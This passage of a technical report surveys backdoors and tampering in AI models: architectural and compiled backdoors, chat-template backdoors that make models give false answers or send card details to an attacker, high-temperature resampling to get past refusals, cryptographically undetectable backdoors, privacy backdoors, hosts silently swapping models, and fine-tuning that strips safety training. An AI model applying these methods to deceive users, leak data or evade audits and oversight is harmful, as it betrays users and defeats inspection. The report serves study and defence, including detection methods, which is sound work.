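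With the trigger, BERT's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 23.6% on classifying emotions and from 86.2% to 9.3% on classifying financial news. On two sets of film reviews it fell only to 54.4% and 60.9%. The reviews have only two classes, so random guessing would be right about half the time, and noise can't reliably push accuracy below that, though Miah and Bi regard the smaller drop as a possible limitation of the attack. An attacker who wanted a particular wrong answer would need a more precise method than adding noise.

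Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, achieved this precision in models that answer questions about images. They replaced the noise with a fixed list of numbers, s, called a steering vector. If h is the model's internal state at a chosen layer, the altered program computes

h′ = h + t × s

where t is again 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. To find s, they ran the model on two sets of prompts, one that produced the behaviour they wanted and one that didn't, and took the difference between the average internal states. For one behaviour, refusing to answer, 32 pairs of prompts were enough. The trigger then made Qwen3-VL-8B refuse every question in two test sets, and LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 98.7% and 99.8% of them. Accuracy on ordinary questions was unchanged. Other steering vectors made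 models misjudge harmful images or name the wrong brand of car.

This control probably makes the attack less persistent. A steering vector has its intended meaning only in relation to the weights that produced it. Fine-tuning doesn't change the detector or the vector, but if a user retrained the model from random weights, the same numbers would point in an arbitrary direction. The trigger might still disrupt the model, much as Miah and Bi's noise does, but would be unlikely to produce the attacker's chosen behaviour.

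An altered architecture can also do things that altered weights can't. A server often processes several users' requests together in a batch to save time, but the model's operations normally keep each request separate, so one user's text has no effect on another's answer, whatever the weights are. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes added operations that break this separation when a trigger appears. Childress and colleagues explain that such operations can copy another user's output, overwrite it or subtly bias it. If the host is running the altered architecture, the attacker only needs to be an ordinary customer whose request lands in the same batch as the victim's.

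### Altered computation graphs

Developers can export a model as a computation graph, a file that lists the model's operations and how they connect. ONNX, an open format for such files, lets the same model run in different software and on different chips. An attacker who edits the exported graph can add a branch that is not in the developer's source code. The security company HiddenLayer demonstrated such an attack, called ShadowLogic. Childress and colleagues report that it survived full retraining on ImageNet.

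A compiler then translates the graph into instructions for a particular processor. In *ImpNet* (2022), a malicious compiler inserts a backdoor during this translation, so the developer's code and weights are both clean. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on images and text, with no loss of accuracy on clean inputs. Learned backdoors rarely do as well, but this one checks the input for an exact pattern instead of learning the pattern from examples.

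The added instructions are hard to find. *ImpNet* examined an infected copy of BERT and found that the overall structure of the compiled program looked the same as in a clean copy. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line part of the program. *ImpNet* considers detection from the compiled model intractable in general, though possible for someone who already knows exactly how the attack works.

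It is unclear whether anyone has used an architectural backdoor outside research. The security company Protect AI scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings in 51,700 models. Childress and colleagues cite these totals as evidence of the threat, but the totals appear to cover many kinds of problem besides architectural backdoors. The scanner flagged some models specifically for architectural backdoors, including a public ONNX file called SoccerTwos. However, no public analysis had shown that any of the suspicious branches could be triggered, so Childress and colleagues treat them as unconfirmed.

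### Backdoors in chat templates

A chat model receives a conversation as one continuous sequence of tokens. The chat template is a small program that builds this sequence, adding markers to separate the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier answers. It runs every time the model produces an answer. If m is the conversation and T is the template, the model computes

f(T(m); A, θ)

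An attacker can replace T with an altered template, T′. T′ produces the same text as T unless the user's latest message contains the trigger. If it does, T′ adds a hidden instruction at the front of the text, in the position reserved for the system prompt. Developers train models to give instructions in that position high priority, so the model follows the hidden instruction even though its weights are unchanged.

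The way people distribute models makes this attack practical. Developers usually publish full-precision weights, and other people convert them into smaller quantised versions, often in GGUF, a format that stores the weights, the template and other settings in a single file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, but only 3,130 distinct templates. Anyone can download one of these files, change the template and upload the result under a plausible name.

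Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. The hidden instruction was to give plausible but false answers to factual questions. Each model answered 500 questions with the clean template and 500 with the altered one, both with and without the trigger phrase. The table shows the results for five of the families and the average for all 18 models.

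| Model family | Clean template, no trigger | Altered template, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 89.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-OSS | 75.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen | 91.4% | 25.3% |
| Mistral | 85.7% | 16.1% |
| Gemma | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| All 18 models | 89.6% | 14.8% |

The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth. In one, the model generated the claim that Nikola Tesla's father wanted him to become a doctor, when his father actually wanted him to become a priest.

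When either the trigger or the altered template was missing, the backdoor was inactive and accuracy changed by only 1.7 percentage points on average. For GPT-OSS it changed by 6 points. The altered template can't have caused this difference, because without the trigger it produces the same text as the clean one. Either the trigger phrase itself affected the answers, or they varied by chance.

In a separate test, the hidden instruction told models to include a web address chosen by the attacker. The models included it in about 90% of answers when the address was visible, 81% when it was hidden in the formatting and 67% when it was encoded. No model included it without an active backdoor. Fogel and colleagues also ran three of the models on four inference engines, the programs that load a model and generate its answers. Success rates differed by less than 5% on average, as expected if every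 engine runs the same template and passes the same text to the model.

The consequences are more serious when a model can act on a user's behalf. Fogel and colleagues gave a web-browsing agent a shopping task on a mock website. In all four trials with the trigger, the agent sent the customer's card details to the attacker's server and then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing to the attacker in three trials without the trigger. On AgentDojo, a standard test of attacks on agents, the attack's success rate was 69% for GPT-OSS-20B and 61% for Mistral-8B but only 19% for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B often reasoned only about the user's task or ran out of tokens before finishing its reasoning, so its lower rate doesn't show that it recognised the attack.

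### Decoding settings and refusals

A user who runs an open-weight model also controls its decoding settings, which determine how the software chooses each word. In 2023, Huang and colleagues weakened the effect of safety training in open-weight chat models, including Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon, by changing these settings and removing the system prompt. Both changes made harmful answers more likely, and neither required any training.

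Raising the temperature makes unlikely words more likely, because the software divides the model's score for each possible word by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model has a 98% chance of starting with a refusal and a 2% chance of starting to answer, a ratio of 49 to 1. Raising the temperature to 2 reduces this ratio to its square root, 7 to 1, so the chance of an answer rises to 12.5%. A user who asks ten times then has a 74% chance of getting at least one answer, compared with 18% at temperature 1. With greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely word, the model would refuse every time.

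Recent models still show this weakness. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested seven open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families at temperature 2. On prompts that a model had refused under greedy decoding, it still refused 91.9% of the time on average. But when they generated ten answers to each prompt, 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal. Such an answer isn't necessarily harmful, and the test prompts also included harmless requests that a model might have refused by mistake.

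High temperatures used to make text incoherent, which made them less useful to attackers. Newer sampling methods exclude the least likely words at each step, so the text stays readable at those temperatures.

The effect is small at ordinary temperatures. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that four models' average score for responding consistently to the same prompt fell from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1. The models complied least often at temperature 1, in 3.0% of cases, perhaps because some answers were too incoherent to count as compliance. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) repeated its safety test three times on 26 open-weight models and found no significant variation in refusals.

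These findings are compatible with those of Howard and colleagues, because a model's overall refusal rate can stay steady while its response to a particular prompt changes between attempts. The overall rate is the right measure for comparing models, but an attacker can keep asking until one attempt succeeds.

Howard and colleagues also propose a defence. The software first generates the beginning of the greedy answer, and if that looks like a refusal, it returns the greedy answer in full. Otherwise it discards this text and samples normally. At temperature 2, this raised the share of refusals preserved to 98.3%, with little extra delay. A host can impose such a check on its customers, but someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out.

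### Which alterations count as changes to the model

An added branch in the source code or the computation graph changes A in f(x; A, θ), so it is a model change. A malicious compiler also changes the architecture, even though the developer's original files stay clean, because the compiled program that people run performs operations that the original doesn't. Steering vectors also belong with the architecture. They are stored in the model's file alongside the weights, but they have an effect only because the attacker added an operation that uses them.

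The chat template is harder to classify. By this report's definition, a template backdoor is an input-change attack, because T′ changes neither A nor θ. The hidden instruction reaches the model as part of its input, as a false document does when an attacker plants one in a database that the model consults. Restoring the original template restores the original behaviour exactly. One could still argue that the template belongs to the model, since developers train the model to expect a particular format and users receive the model and template in one file. A template backdoor also has a trigger, an attack success rate and a clean accuracy, like any other backdoor.

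Hiding an instruction in the template is an unusual input-change attack because the supplier of the file carries it out. Yang and colleagues describe input-change attackers as malicious users, so a company that relied on this description might check what its users type but not the template it downloaded. Filters on users' messages can't catch the hidden instruction because the template adds it separately.

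Decoding settings are even further removed from the model, because they take effect after it has calculated its probabilities. Altered defaults are still a borderline case, as discussed earlier, but anyone can easily undo them by choosing other values.

### What a reviewer can read

| Part | What a reviewer sees | How to remove an alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Millions or billions of numbers | Restore the original weights or retrain from scratch |
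| Architecture in source code | A readable program | Use a trusted version of the code |
| Computation graph | A list of operations, often very long | Export the model again from trusted code |
| Compiled program | Instructions for a processor | Compile again with a trusted compiler |
| Chat template | A short readable program | Use the developer's original template |
| Default decoding settings | A few named values | Enter the intended values |

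Readable code is easier to check than weights, but reviewers often miss a backdoor in it. Childress and colleagues cite a study by Langford and colleagues in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added branch. Briglia and colleagues also think such backdoors are hard to detect by reading the code alone, particularly in models that combine several interacting modules. An attacker can write the trigger detector as ordinary arithmetic, without an obvious "if the trigger appears" statement, and give its parts harmless names. Even a reviewer who spots the line that adds a steering vector can't tell from the vector's numbers what behaviour it produces.

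Templates should be easier to review because they are plain text and much shorter than a model's full code. Fogel and colleagues' backdoor added fewer than ten lines, which a line-by-line comparison with the developer's original would reveal. But many organisations customise their templates for legitimate reasons, so a difference alone doesn't prove tampering. Hugging Face's security scans raised no warning when Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered models. The scans looked for malware and unsafe file formats, and the altered templates contained only ordinary template commands and a few sentences of English.

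## When the service provider is the attacker

A reviewer can look for an altered program or template only in files the provider hands over, and the customer of a hosted model receives no files. Yang and colleagues use "service provider" for any party that trains, publishes or hosts a model, but these parties differ in what they can alter and what their clients can check. An employee or intruder who misuses a provider's access is a separate case, because the provider is then also a victim.

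### Four positions

| Position | What the attacker can change | What the client can inspect | Whom the attack harms | What could deter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm hired to train | Training data, loss function, random numbers and weights | The finished weights | The client, and the people about whom its model makes decisions | A second firm repeating part of the training |
| Publisher of weights | Weights, code, template and settings, up to the moment of release | Every published file | Anyone who builds on the model, and their users | Public scrutiny, if the publisher has a reputation to lose |
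| Host | The model and the software around it, at any time and for any customer | Inputs and outputs | The host's customers and their users | Regular tests of the answers, backed by a contract |
| Insider or intruder | Whatever the misused access reaches | The same as with an honest provider | The provider and its clients | Access controls, and a record of every change |

A firm hired to train a model knows the client's task and can tailor a backdoor to it, as in BadNets, the first attack on outsourced training. But the firm works under a contract, so a client who finds the backdoor knows whom to blame.

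A publisher gives everyone the same files and usually can't tell who will use them. One careful downloader can expose the attack to all the others, and the file remains as evidence. The risk of exposure should worry a well-known company more than someone with an anonymous account on a model hub, who can open another account.

A provider can send one customer's requests to a different model and switch back the next day, without hiding anything in the original model's weights. The customer will have only the answers as evidence. An insider or intruder may be able to do the same. The threat of losing a contract won't stop someone with a stolen password, but it gives the provider a reason to restrict who can change the weights. The customer's own tests work equally well no matter who made the change.

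Most of these deterrents depend on somebody detecting the alteration, and for some backdoors there is a mathematical proof that the client can't.

### The bank and its loan classifier

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a firm called Snoogle to train a loan classifier. The classifier approves or refuses each application based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests the classifier on applications it held back from training and finds it as accurate as Snoogle promised.

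Snoogle can still turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few bits of the application, such as the least significant bits of the requested amount, so it can sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service. The accuracy test doesn't detect this backdoor, just as it doesn't detect the one triggered by a sticker on a road sign in BadNets. Anyone who sees the sticker can copy it, but Snoogle's changes depend on a secret key and can differ from one application to the next.

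The formal definition involves three algorithms. The honest training algorithm returns a classifier h, whose output is 1 for approval and −1 for refusal. The attacker's algorithm returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key. An activation algorithm uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ such that

‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

where γ limits the size of the change.

Now let D be a test that outputs 1 when it judges a classifier to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D,

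|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security parameter comparable to the length of a cryptographic key. "Negligible" means that the difference eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other fraction of this form as n grows. A test that guesses at random has a difference of zero, so no efficient test does noticeably better than guessing.

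A backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for tests that can only query the classifier, and white-box undetectable if it also holds for tests that are given the full architecture and weights. Here the terms describe the access of the person looking for the backdoor, not the attacker's. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version in which the test has access only to averages, such as the expected loss. The bank's accuracy check is a test of this kind.

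### A backdoor that checks a signature

The construction for black-box undetectability starts from a checksum. The attacker divides the entries of the classifier's input into n groups and picks a secret bit for each group. An added part of the network checks whether the number of non-negative entries in each group is odd or even, and it takes over the output only if all n results match the secret bits. An arbitrary input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a million for n = 20. The attacker can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one entry in each group, and uses one further entry to set the answer.

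The weakness is that anyone who reads the network can find the secret bits and use the backdoor too. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the checksum with a digital signature, the technique that lets a computer confirm that a software update comes from its maker. The maker signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a public key but can't produce a new one. Let w be the main part of the application, y a bit that encodes the answer the attacker wants, and σ the bits that can hold a signature. The altered classifier is

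h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

The classifier contains only the public key. If the bank found an input on which h̃ and h gave different answers, it would have forged a valid signature without the private key. A secure signature scheme makes this infeasible, even for someone who has read the whole classifier.

The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. The construction works for any training algorithm, and the attacker doesn't need the training data.

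The backdoor is also "non-replicable". If the bank obtains a thousand applications that Snoogle has cleaned, it has a thousand valid signatures, but these don't help it sign a different application. Nor would they help a customer who wanted to set up a rival cleaning service.

However, a reviewer with the full network may notice that it contains a signature check, and could then reject the model. The architectural backdoors in the last section have the same weakness, but here reading the detector doesn't reveal a usable trigger, so the reviewer couldn't activate the backdoor. Some signature checks fit into a neural network of only four layers, so they might look fairly natural inside a larger one, but Goldwasser and colleagues don't prove that they would go unnoticed.

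An attacker can make the backdoor survive further training by the client. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be converted into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every loss function. The converted network has enough redundancy that changing any single weight does not affect the output, so gradient descent never changes the weights. This could expose the attacker, though, because a client who tried to fine-tune the network would see that training had no effect.

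### Tampering only with the random numbers

White-box undetectability is much harder to achieve, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for certain simple networks. The main example is learning with random Fourier features, in which the classifier is

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The training algorithm draws the numbers in each gᵢ at random from a normal distribution and leaves them fixed. It learns only the output weights wᵢ.

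The attacker runs this algorithm exactly as the client specified, on the client's own data, but draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction. Adding the secret key to x shifts every product gᵢ · x by approximately a whole number plus one half. Since cos(2π(z + ½)) = −cos(2πz), every feature changes sign. Suppose two features have values 0.8 and −0.3 and output weights 1 and 2. The sum is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the bank approves the loan. With the key added, the features are −0.8 and 0.3 and the sum is −0.2, so the bank refuses the loan. The attacker doesn't need to know the output weights, because changing the sign of every feature reverses the decision whatever the weights are.

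The proof that nobody can recognise the altered gᵢ depends on the difficulty of a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is to tell normally distributed random numbers from numbers with a faint periodic pattern in an unknown direction. Other researchers had shown that solving it would solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers and base new encryption standards on them. A second construction, for networks with one hidden layer of another type, depends on the difficulty of finding a sparse pattern in noisy data.

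The change to the input can also be very small. An input with d numbers normally has to move about √d to reach a different class, but with the backdoor it has to move only about d^ε, for a small ε. If d is 10,000 and ε is 0.1, these distances are 100 and 2.5, ignoring constants.

This backdoor is easy to copy once somebody has used it. The key is x′ − x, so a bank that obtained both the original and cleaned versions of one application could calculate it. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

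### Certifying that a classifier is robust

These results also limit what an inspector can certify. An adversarial example is an input that has been changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Suppose a training algorithm produces classifiers that have no adversarial examples. If an undetectable backdoor exists for that algorithm, an attacker can produce a classifier that has an adversarial example for every input, yet no efficient test can distinguish it from a robust one. No efficient inspection can therefore pass the robust classifiers and fail the backdoored ones, because doing so would detect the backdoor.

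Because the signature construction works for every training algorithm, nobody can certify robustness in general just by querying a classifier. For inspectors who can read the weights, the proof covers only the random-feature networks, including those whose output weights come from a method designed for robustness. The proof doesn't rule out certifying the training process or altering the classifier to make it robust.

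Goldwasser and colleagues consider verified training, in which the trainer supplies a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed algorithm. The proof also has to cover the random numbers used in training, since tampering with them is enough to plant the backdoor. The client could supply these numbers, the trainer could prove that it sampled them correctly, or several servers could generate them jointly, provided that at least one is honest. Producing such proofs takes considerably more computation than the training. They also suit only a client who knows which algorithm to run but lacks the computers, because a client who hires the trainer for its expertise has no agreed algorithm to check.

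The other remedy is to make several copies of each input, add random noise to each copy, and average the classifier's scores. If Snoogle's backdoor depends on the pence in the requested amount, averaging over amounts that differ by up to £50 removes its effect but makes the classifier somewhat less accurate on borderline applications. If Snoogle knows about the £50, it can make the backdoor depend on the thousands instead. The noise has to be larger than the attacker's change, and enough noise to protect against every attacker could make the classifier useless.

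### Statistically undetectable backdoors

The 2022 results would fail if someone found a fast way to solve the mathematical problems they rely on. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) removes part of this dependence. Its backdoor leaves so little trace in the weights that even a test with unlimited computing power would do little better than guessing whether a model contains it.

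Their backdoor lets the trainer make the model treat two different inputs as almost the same, rather than treat two similar inputs differently. In a system that matches photographs by comparing feature vectors, this could produce false matches.

The theorem applies to networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must multiply the input by a random matrix A with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n, and A must stay fixed during training. The remaining layers can be trained in any way that doesn't make them stretch some distances far more than others. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, like the brightness values in a digital image.

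The secret is a list z of n numbers, each 1 or −1, such that Az is almost zero. For any input x, the trainer can then use x′ = x + z, because

Ax′ = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

and the later layers receive almost the same numbers in both cases. Take a matrix with a single row, (0.7, −1.2, 0.5), and let z = (1, 1, 1). The inputs (3, 5, 2) and (4, 6, 3) both give −2.9, so the rest of the network can't tell them apart. With three columns, anyone can find z by trying all eight possibilities. With 784 columns, there are 2⁷⁸⁴.

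Finding a list z that A nearly cancels is as hard for a trainer who starts with A as for everyone else, so the trainer chooses z first and then draws a random A that nearly cancels it. Honestly drawn matrices of this shape also have such lists, so the resulting matrix looks ordinary, and finding a suitable z would not prove that the trainer had cheated.

The theorem has two parts. The total variation distance between the honest and backdoored models, which is the largest advantage that any test can have over guessing, is at most about

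√(m/n)

The strength of the backdoor is at least about

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × β)

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. Strength compares the closest pair of outputs that an efficient outsider can produce with the pairs that the trainer can produce. A strength of 1,000 means that the trainer's pairs are at least 1,000 times as close. This second part still needs a cryptographic assumption, again the hardness of lattice problems, because an outsider with unlimited time could search for z.

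The guarantee of undetectability is weak at realistic sizes. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, √(m/n) is 0.1, so the best test could have an advantage of around 10 percentage points, ignoring constants and logarithms. Bogdanov and colleagues show that a simple test, which adds up the squares of the matrix entries, achieves an advantage of this order. In their demonstration on pictures of clothing, A had 256 rows and 784 columns, so the same formula gives 0.57, which guarantees very little. They leave the exact figure for such cases to future work.

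In small trials, three search algorithms found nothing nearly as strong as the planted backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues planted a vector z in matrices with 100 columns and 10, 20 or 30 rows. The best competitor the algorithms found had an Az between about 190 million and 390 million times as long as the planted one. These matrices were outside the range in which the theorem guarantees statistical undetectability, although a standard test for normally distributed data found nothing unusual in a 30-row example.

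The main advances over the 2022 work are that the networks can have many layers and that the trainer can provably do something others cannot. The 2022 backdoor based on continuous learning with errors was undetectable, but it gave its owner no advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues report that an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

| | Signature check | Random Fourier features | Planted z |
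|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier with long enough inputs | One hidden layer with fixed random features | Many layers, with a fixed random first layer |
| Who can't detect it | Efficient testers who only query the model | Efficient testers with all the weights | Any tester with all the weights, up to an advantage of about √(m/n) |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Lattice problems are hard | None for hiding it, hard lattice problems for keeping z secret |
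| Can someone copy it after seeing it used? | No | Yes, by subtraction | Yes, by subtraction |

The planted z also makes it harder to call the model altered, because honest training could have produced almost any of these matrices. Knowing z sets the attacker apart. An honest trainer could even use z to prove ownership, by showing that the model gives nearly the same output for z as for an all-zero input.

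### What follows for language models

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. This is true of a detector that has to catch every possible backdoor, but a particular backdoor may still be easy to find. Some of the edits to language models in earlier sections were easy to spot by comparing the weights with the original.

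No white-box theorem covers a language model trained in the usual way. The random-feature networks have one hidden layer, and its random weights stay fixed during training. A language model also starts from random weights, but training changes all of them over many steps, and nobody has proved that a backdoor in the starting weights would survive. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept for this reason. The planted z needs a fixed random first layer, whereas a language model begins with learned word embeddings. The planted z construction also doesn't cover many ordinary classifiers, because a final layer that reduces hundreds of numbers to ten class scores violates the condition on distances.

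Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to some language models in 2024. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, this method depends on obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that someone reading the code learns almost nothing beyond what the program does. The method is far too slow for practical use, and the honest models must also contain scrambled circuits, or the backdoored ones would stand out.

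The black-box result matters more for hosted models, because their customers can only send queries. A host could check prompts for a valid signature in ordinary software rather than in a neural network, and no feasible amount of testing would find a prompt that passed. But the theorem concerns detection before anyone uses the backdoor. The bank might still investigate if a group of approved borrowers all failed to repay.

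### Models that capture the client's data

*Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) describes a backdoor meant to capture a client's data, whereas all the previous ones change a model's answers. The publisher alters a pre-trained model so that, when a client fine-tunes it, some of the client's training examples are stored in the weights.

The method recovers a training input x from the changes it causes in a neuron's weights w and bias b. Let the neuron's output be w · x + b when this is positive, and zero otherwise. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output and η is the learning rate, one training step on x changes w by −ηgx and b by −ηg. Dividing the first change by the second gives x. For example, if x is (0.2, 0.9) and ηg is 0.5, w changes by (−0.1, −0.45) and b by −0.5, and dividing gives (0.2, 0.9). The publisher knows the original w and b, so anyone who shares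 the fine-tuned weights with the publisher also reveals x.

In ordinary training, thousands of later steps would mix x with other examples, so Feng and Tramèr designed neurons that activate only once. Few inputs activate such a neuron, and the first one that does causes a correction so large that the neuron outputs zero for all later inputs. It then has no gradient, so further training leaves the stored example intact. This backdoor requires the client to fine-tune the model, whereas the backdoors in earlier sections had to survive fine-tuning.

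The correction has the right sign only if the model misclassifies the captured example. The altered neuron disrupts the model's answer so strongly that it is wrong with probability 1 − 1/C, where C is the number of classes. In a test on small photographs from ten classes, Feng and Tramèr altered 64 neurons, so they could expect to capture at most about 58 images. Most of the recovered images were indistinguishable from the originals.

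The attack also worked on transformers, with more complicated changes to the weights. Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of examples from BERT and the image model ViT, including a question about how people determine the date of Easter. The altered models were less accurate after fine-tuning. ViT scored 83% on a set of object photographs, and BERT scored 78% on classifying questions by type. Some fine-tuning runs could also break down, and the published results exclude those runs. A client would presumably notice a breakdown and try again with other settings. Feng and Tramèr tested only classifiers whose owners fine-tuned every weight, so the results may not apply to LoRA adapters or chatbots.

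The publisher also needs access to the client's fine-tuned model. If the client publishes the weights, the publisher can read the captured data from them. If the client only lets others query the model, the publisher can still find out with certainty whether a chosen record was in the fine-tuning data. Feng and Tramèr also reconstructed a training image from one small network with fewer than 10,000 queries. A client that keeps its fine-tuned model entirely private isn't exposed to this attack.

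Differential privacy offers some protection by limiting the influence of each training record and adding random noise. Its privacy budget ε means, roughly, that one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2,981 for ε = 8. Developers have accepted such weak guarantees because they expected the actual leakage to be much lower. In a test on image models with partly frozen weights, however, a privacy backdoor brought the leakage close to the permitted maximum. The guarantee still held, so a client who doesn't trust the publisher needs to choose a smaller ε.

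### Training the same model on several clouds

A client who hires a trainer can check the work by having other firms repeat part of it. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) divides the training into short stretches. One main server runs all of them, and the client has servers at other cloud companies repeat a random selection with the same starting weights and instructions.

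The returned models are never identical, because the servers process the data in different random orders and use different hardware. But honest servers train their models only on the client's task, while each malicious server also trains a backdoor into its model. The client measures the distance between every pair of models and looks for the tightest cluster. With eight honest and eight malicious servers there are 120 pairs, 28 of them between honest servers, and those 28 distances should be small and similar. A statistical test then shows whether enough of the main server's distances belong to that cluster.

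Jia, Wyllie and colleagues ran this experiment 15 times with different settings, testing 240 servers in total. The method classified 239 of them (99.6%) correctly. It identified all 120 malicious servers and misclassified one of the 120 honest ones as malicious. The paper's abstract gives 99.6% as the share of malicious servers identified, but the detailed results show that this share was 100%. In a smaller test on news classification with BERT, the method classified all five servers correctly.

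The method measures the distance between models by comparing their responses to partly masked versions of some reference images. An attacker can defeat a direct comparison of weights by training the backdoor very slowly, which keeps the weights close to those of an honest model. Even attackers who knew how the method compared responses and which images it used failed to bring their models close enough to the honest ones.

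These results depend on several assumptions. The malicious servers must not cooperate or use the same backdoor, because if they did, their models would form a cluster of their own. The client must know the minimum share of honest servers. The standard version also needs about six honest servers to reach 95% accuracy, and a client may struggle to find that many independent companies. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues describe variants for five or three servers, but these rely either on a threshold the researchers chose to fit their own data or on sending each server the same job several times.

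Checking more of the training takes more computation. If the client repeats the same fifth of the stretches on each of five extra servers, the total amount of training doubles, but a single tampered step still has only a 20% chance of being checked. The client's real odds are better, because a backdoor from a single step would probably fade during later training. For the largest models, even a small amount of repetition would be expensive. The method also covers only classifiers so far, because its distance measure doesn't work for models that generate text.

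Replication is compatible with the theorems on undetectable backdoors. Comparing models is an efficient test, so it could not expose a white-box undetectable backdoor that a trainer had planted through its own choice of random features. But here the client can choose the starting weights, which takes that choice away from the trainer. This works only if the client generates the weights properly, rather than accepting a file of "random" weights from the same firm.

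### Hosts that serve a different model

Replication doesn't help a host's customers, who have no training run to repeat. The most common suspicion about hosts is that they save money by answering with a cheaper model than the one they advertise, such as an older version or a heavily quantised copy, rather than that they plant a backdoor. The advertised model may be unaltered on the host's servers, but the customer receives output from different weights.

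*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites measurements of silent downgrades and model switches at companies that resell access to several developers' models. Some may be accidental, since a reseller can misconfigure its own system. Either way, the customer gets the wrong model and has to work out from the output alone which model produced it.

Researchers have developed statistical tests to detect whether a provider has changed the model it serves. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents one that needs a single answer to each prompt and works with ordinary questions, which makes it harder for the provider to recognise the test and treat it differently. It was tried on quantised, further-trained and completely replaced models, and on three major commercial services.

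A host can make detection harder by substituting the cheaper model for only some requests. If it does so for 10% of them, a customer who sends 200 requests receives about 20 answers from the wrong model, which may all look normal. Answers also differ between honest hosts, because each host chooses its own temperature, repetition penalties and default system prompt. These settings shift all of a host's answers, whereas partial substitution affects only some. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore looks for a small group of answers that the advertised model would have been unusually unlikely to give.

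The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. With 200 requests, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. The customer runs the scoring, which requires the advertised model's probabilities, so the test is best suited to open-weight models.

At these rates, one alarm is weak evidence. If 50 of 1,000 hosts replaced a tenth of their answers, the test would flag about 35 of them, but it could also flag up to 66 of the 950 honest hosts. Repeating the audit would help if the false alarms came from chance, but not if they came from an unusual setting that the host uses every day.

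*AgentProv* (2026) found that text-based tests can wrongly flag an honest host because it adds its own system prompt. It instead compares which software tools the model selects in a set of test situations, and it distinguished the models in all 630 pairs it tried. A customer would also need to know how often the method wrongly flags an honest host.

Dishonest hosts can adapt as well. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites work in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to imitate the features that such tests look for. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes tests based only on output or style as having limited robustness. It examines the reasoning summaries that some services provide with their answers, though these also come from the host.

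Even a perfect test of this kind would show only that the answers match the advertised model's. A host could add a signature-based backdoor to that model and still pass, because the backdoored model would give the same answers as the original to every question the customer could think to ask.

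## When a user of the model is the attacker

A user can download a model and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Unlike a host that adds a backdoor to its model, this user has no customers to deceive, because only they run the altered copy. The harm falls on third parties, such as the target of a fraud that the model helps to plan. If the user publishes the altered copy, they become a provider, and people who download it may also be harmed.

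A customer can also alter a model that stays on its owner's servers by sending training data to a fine-tuning service. Other customers still get the original model. The altered version puts third parties at risk, along with anyone who uses a product the customer builds on it.

### Removing safety training from a private copy

In *Shadow Alignment*, an early study of how easily a user can undo safety training, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models from five organisations on 100 harmful questions with answers. They then asked each model 200 other questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, topics that the 100 examples did not cover. The models' answers broke the safety rules between 0% and 25.5% of the time before the fine-tuning, and between 98% and 99.5% of the time afterwards.

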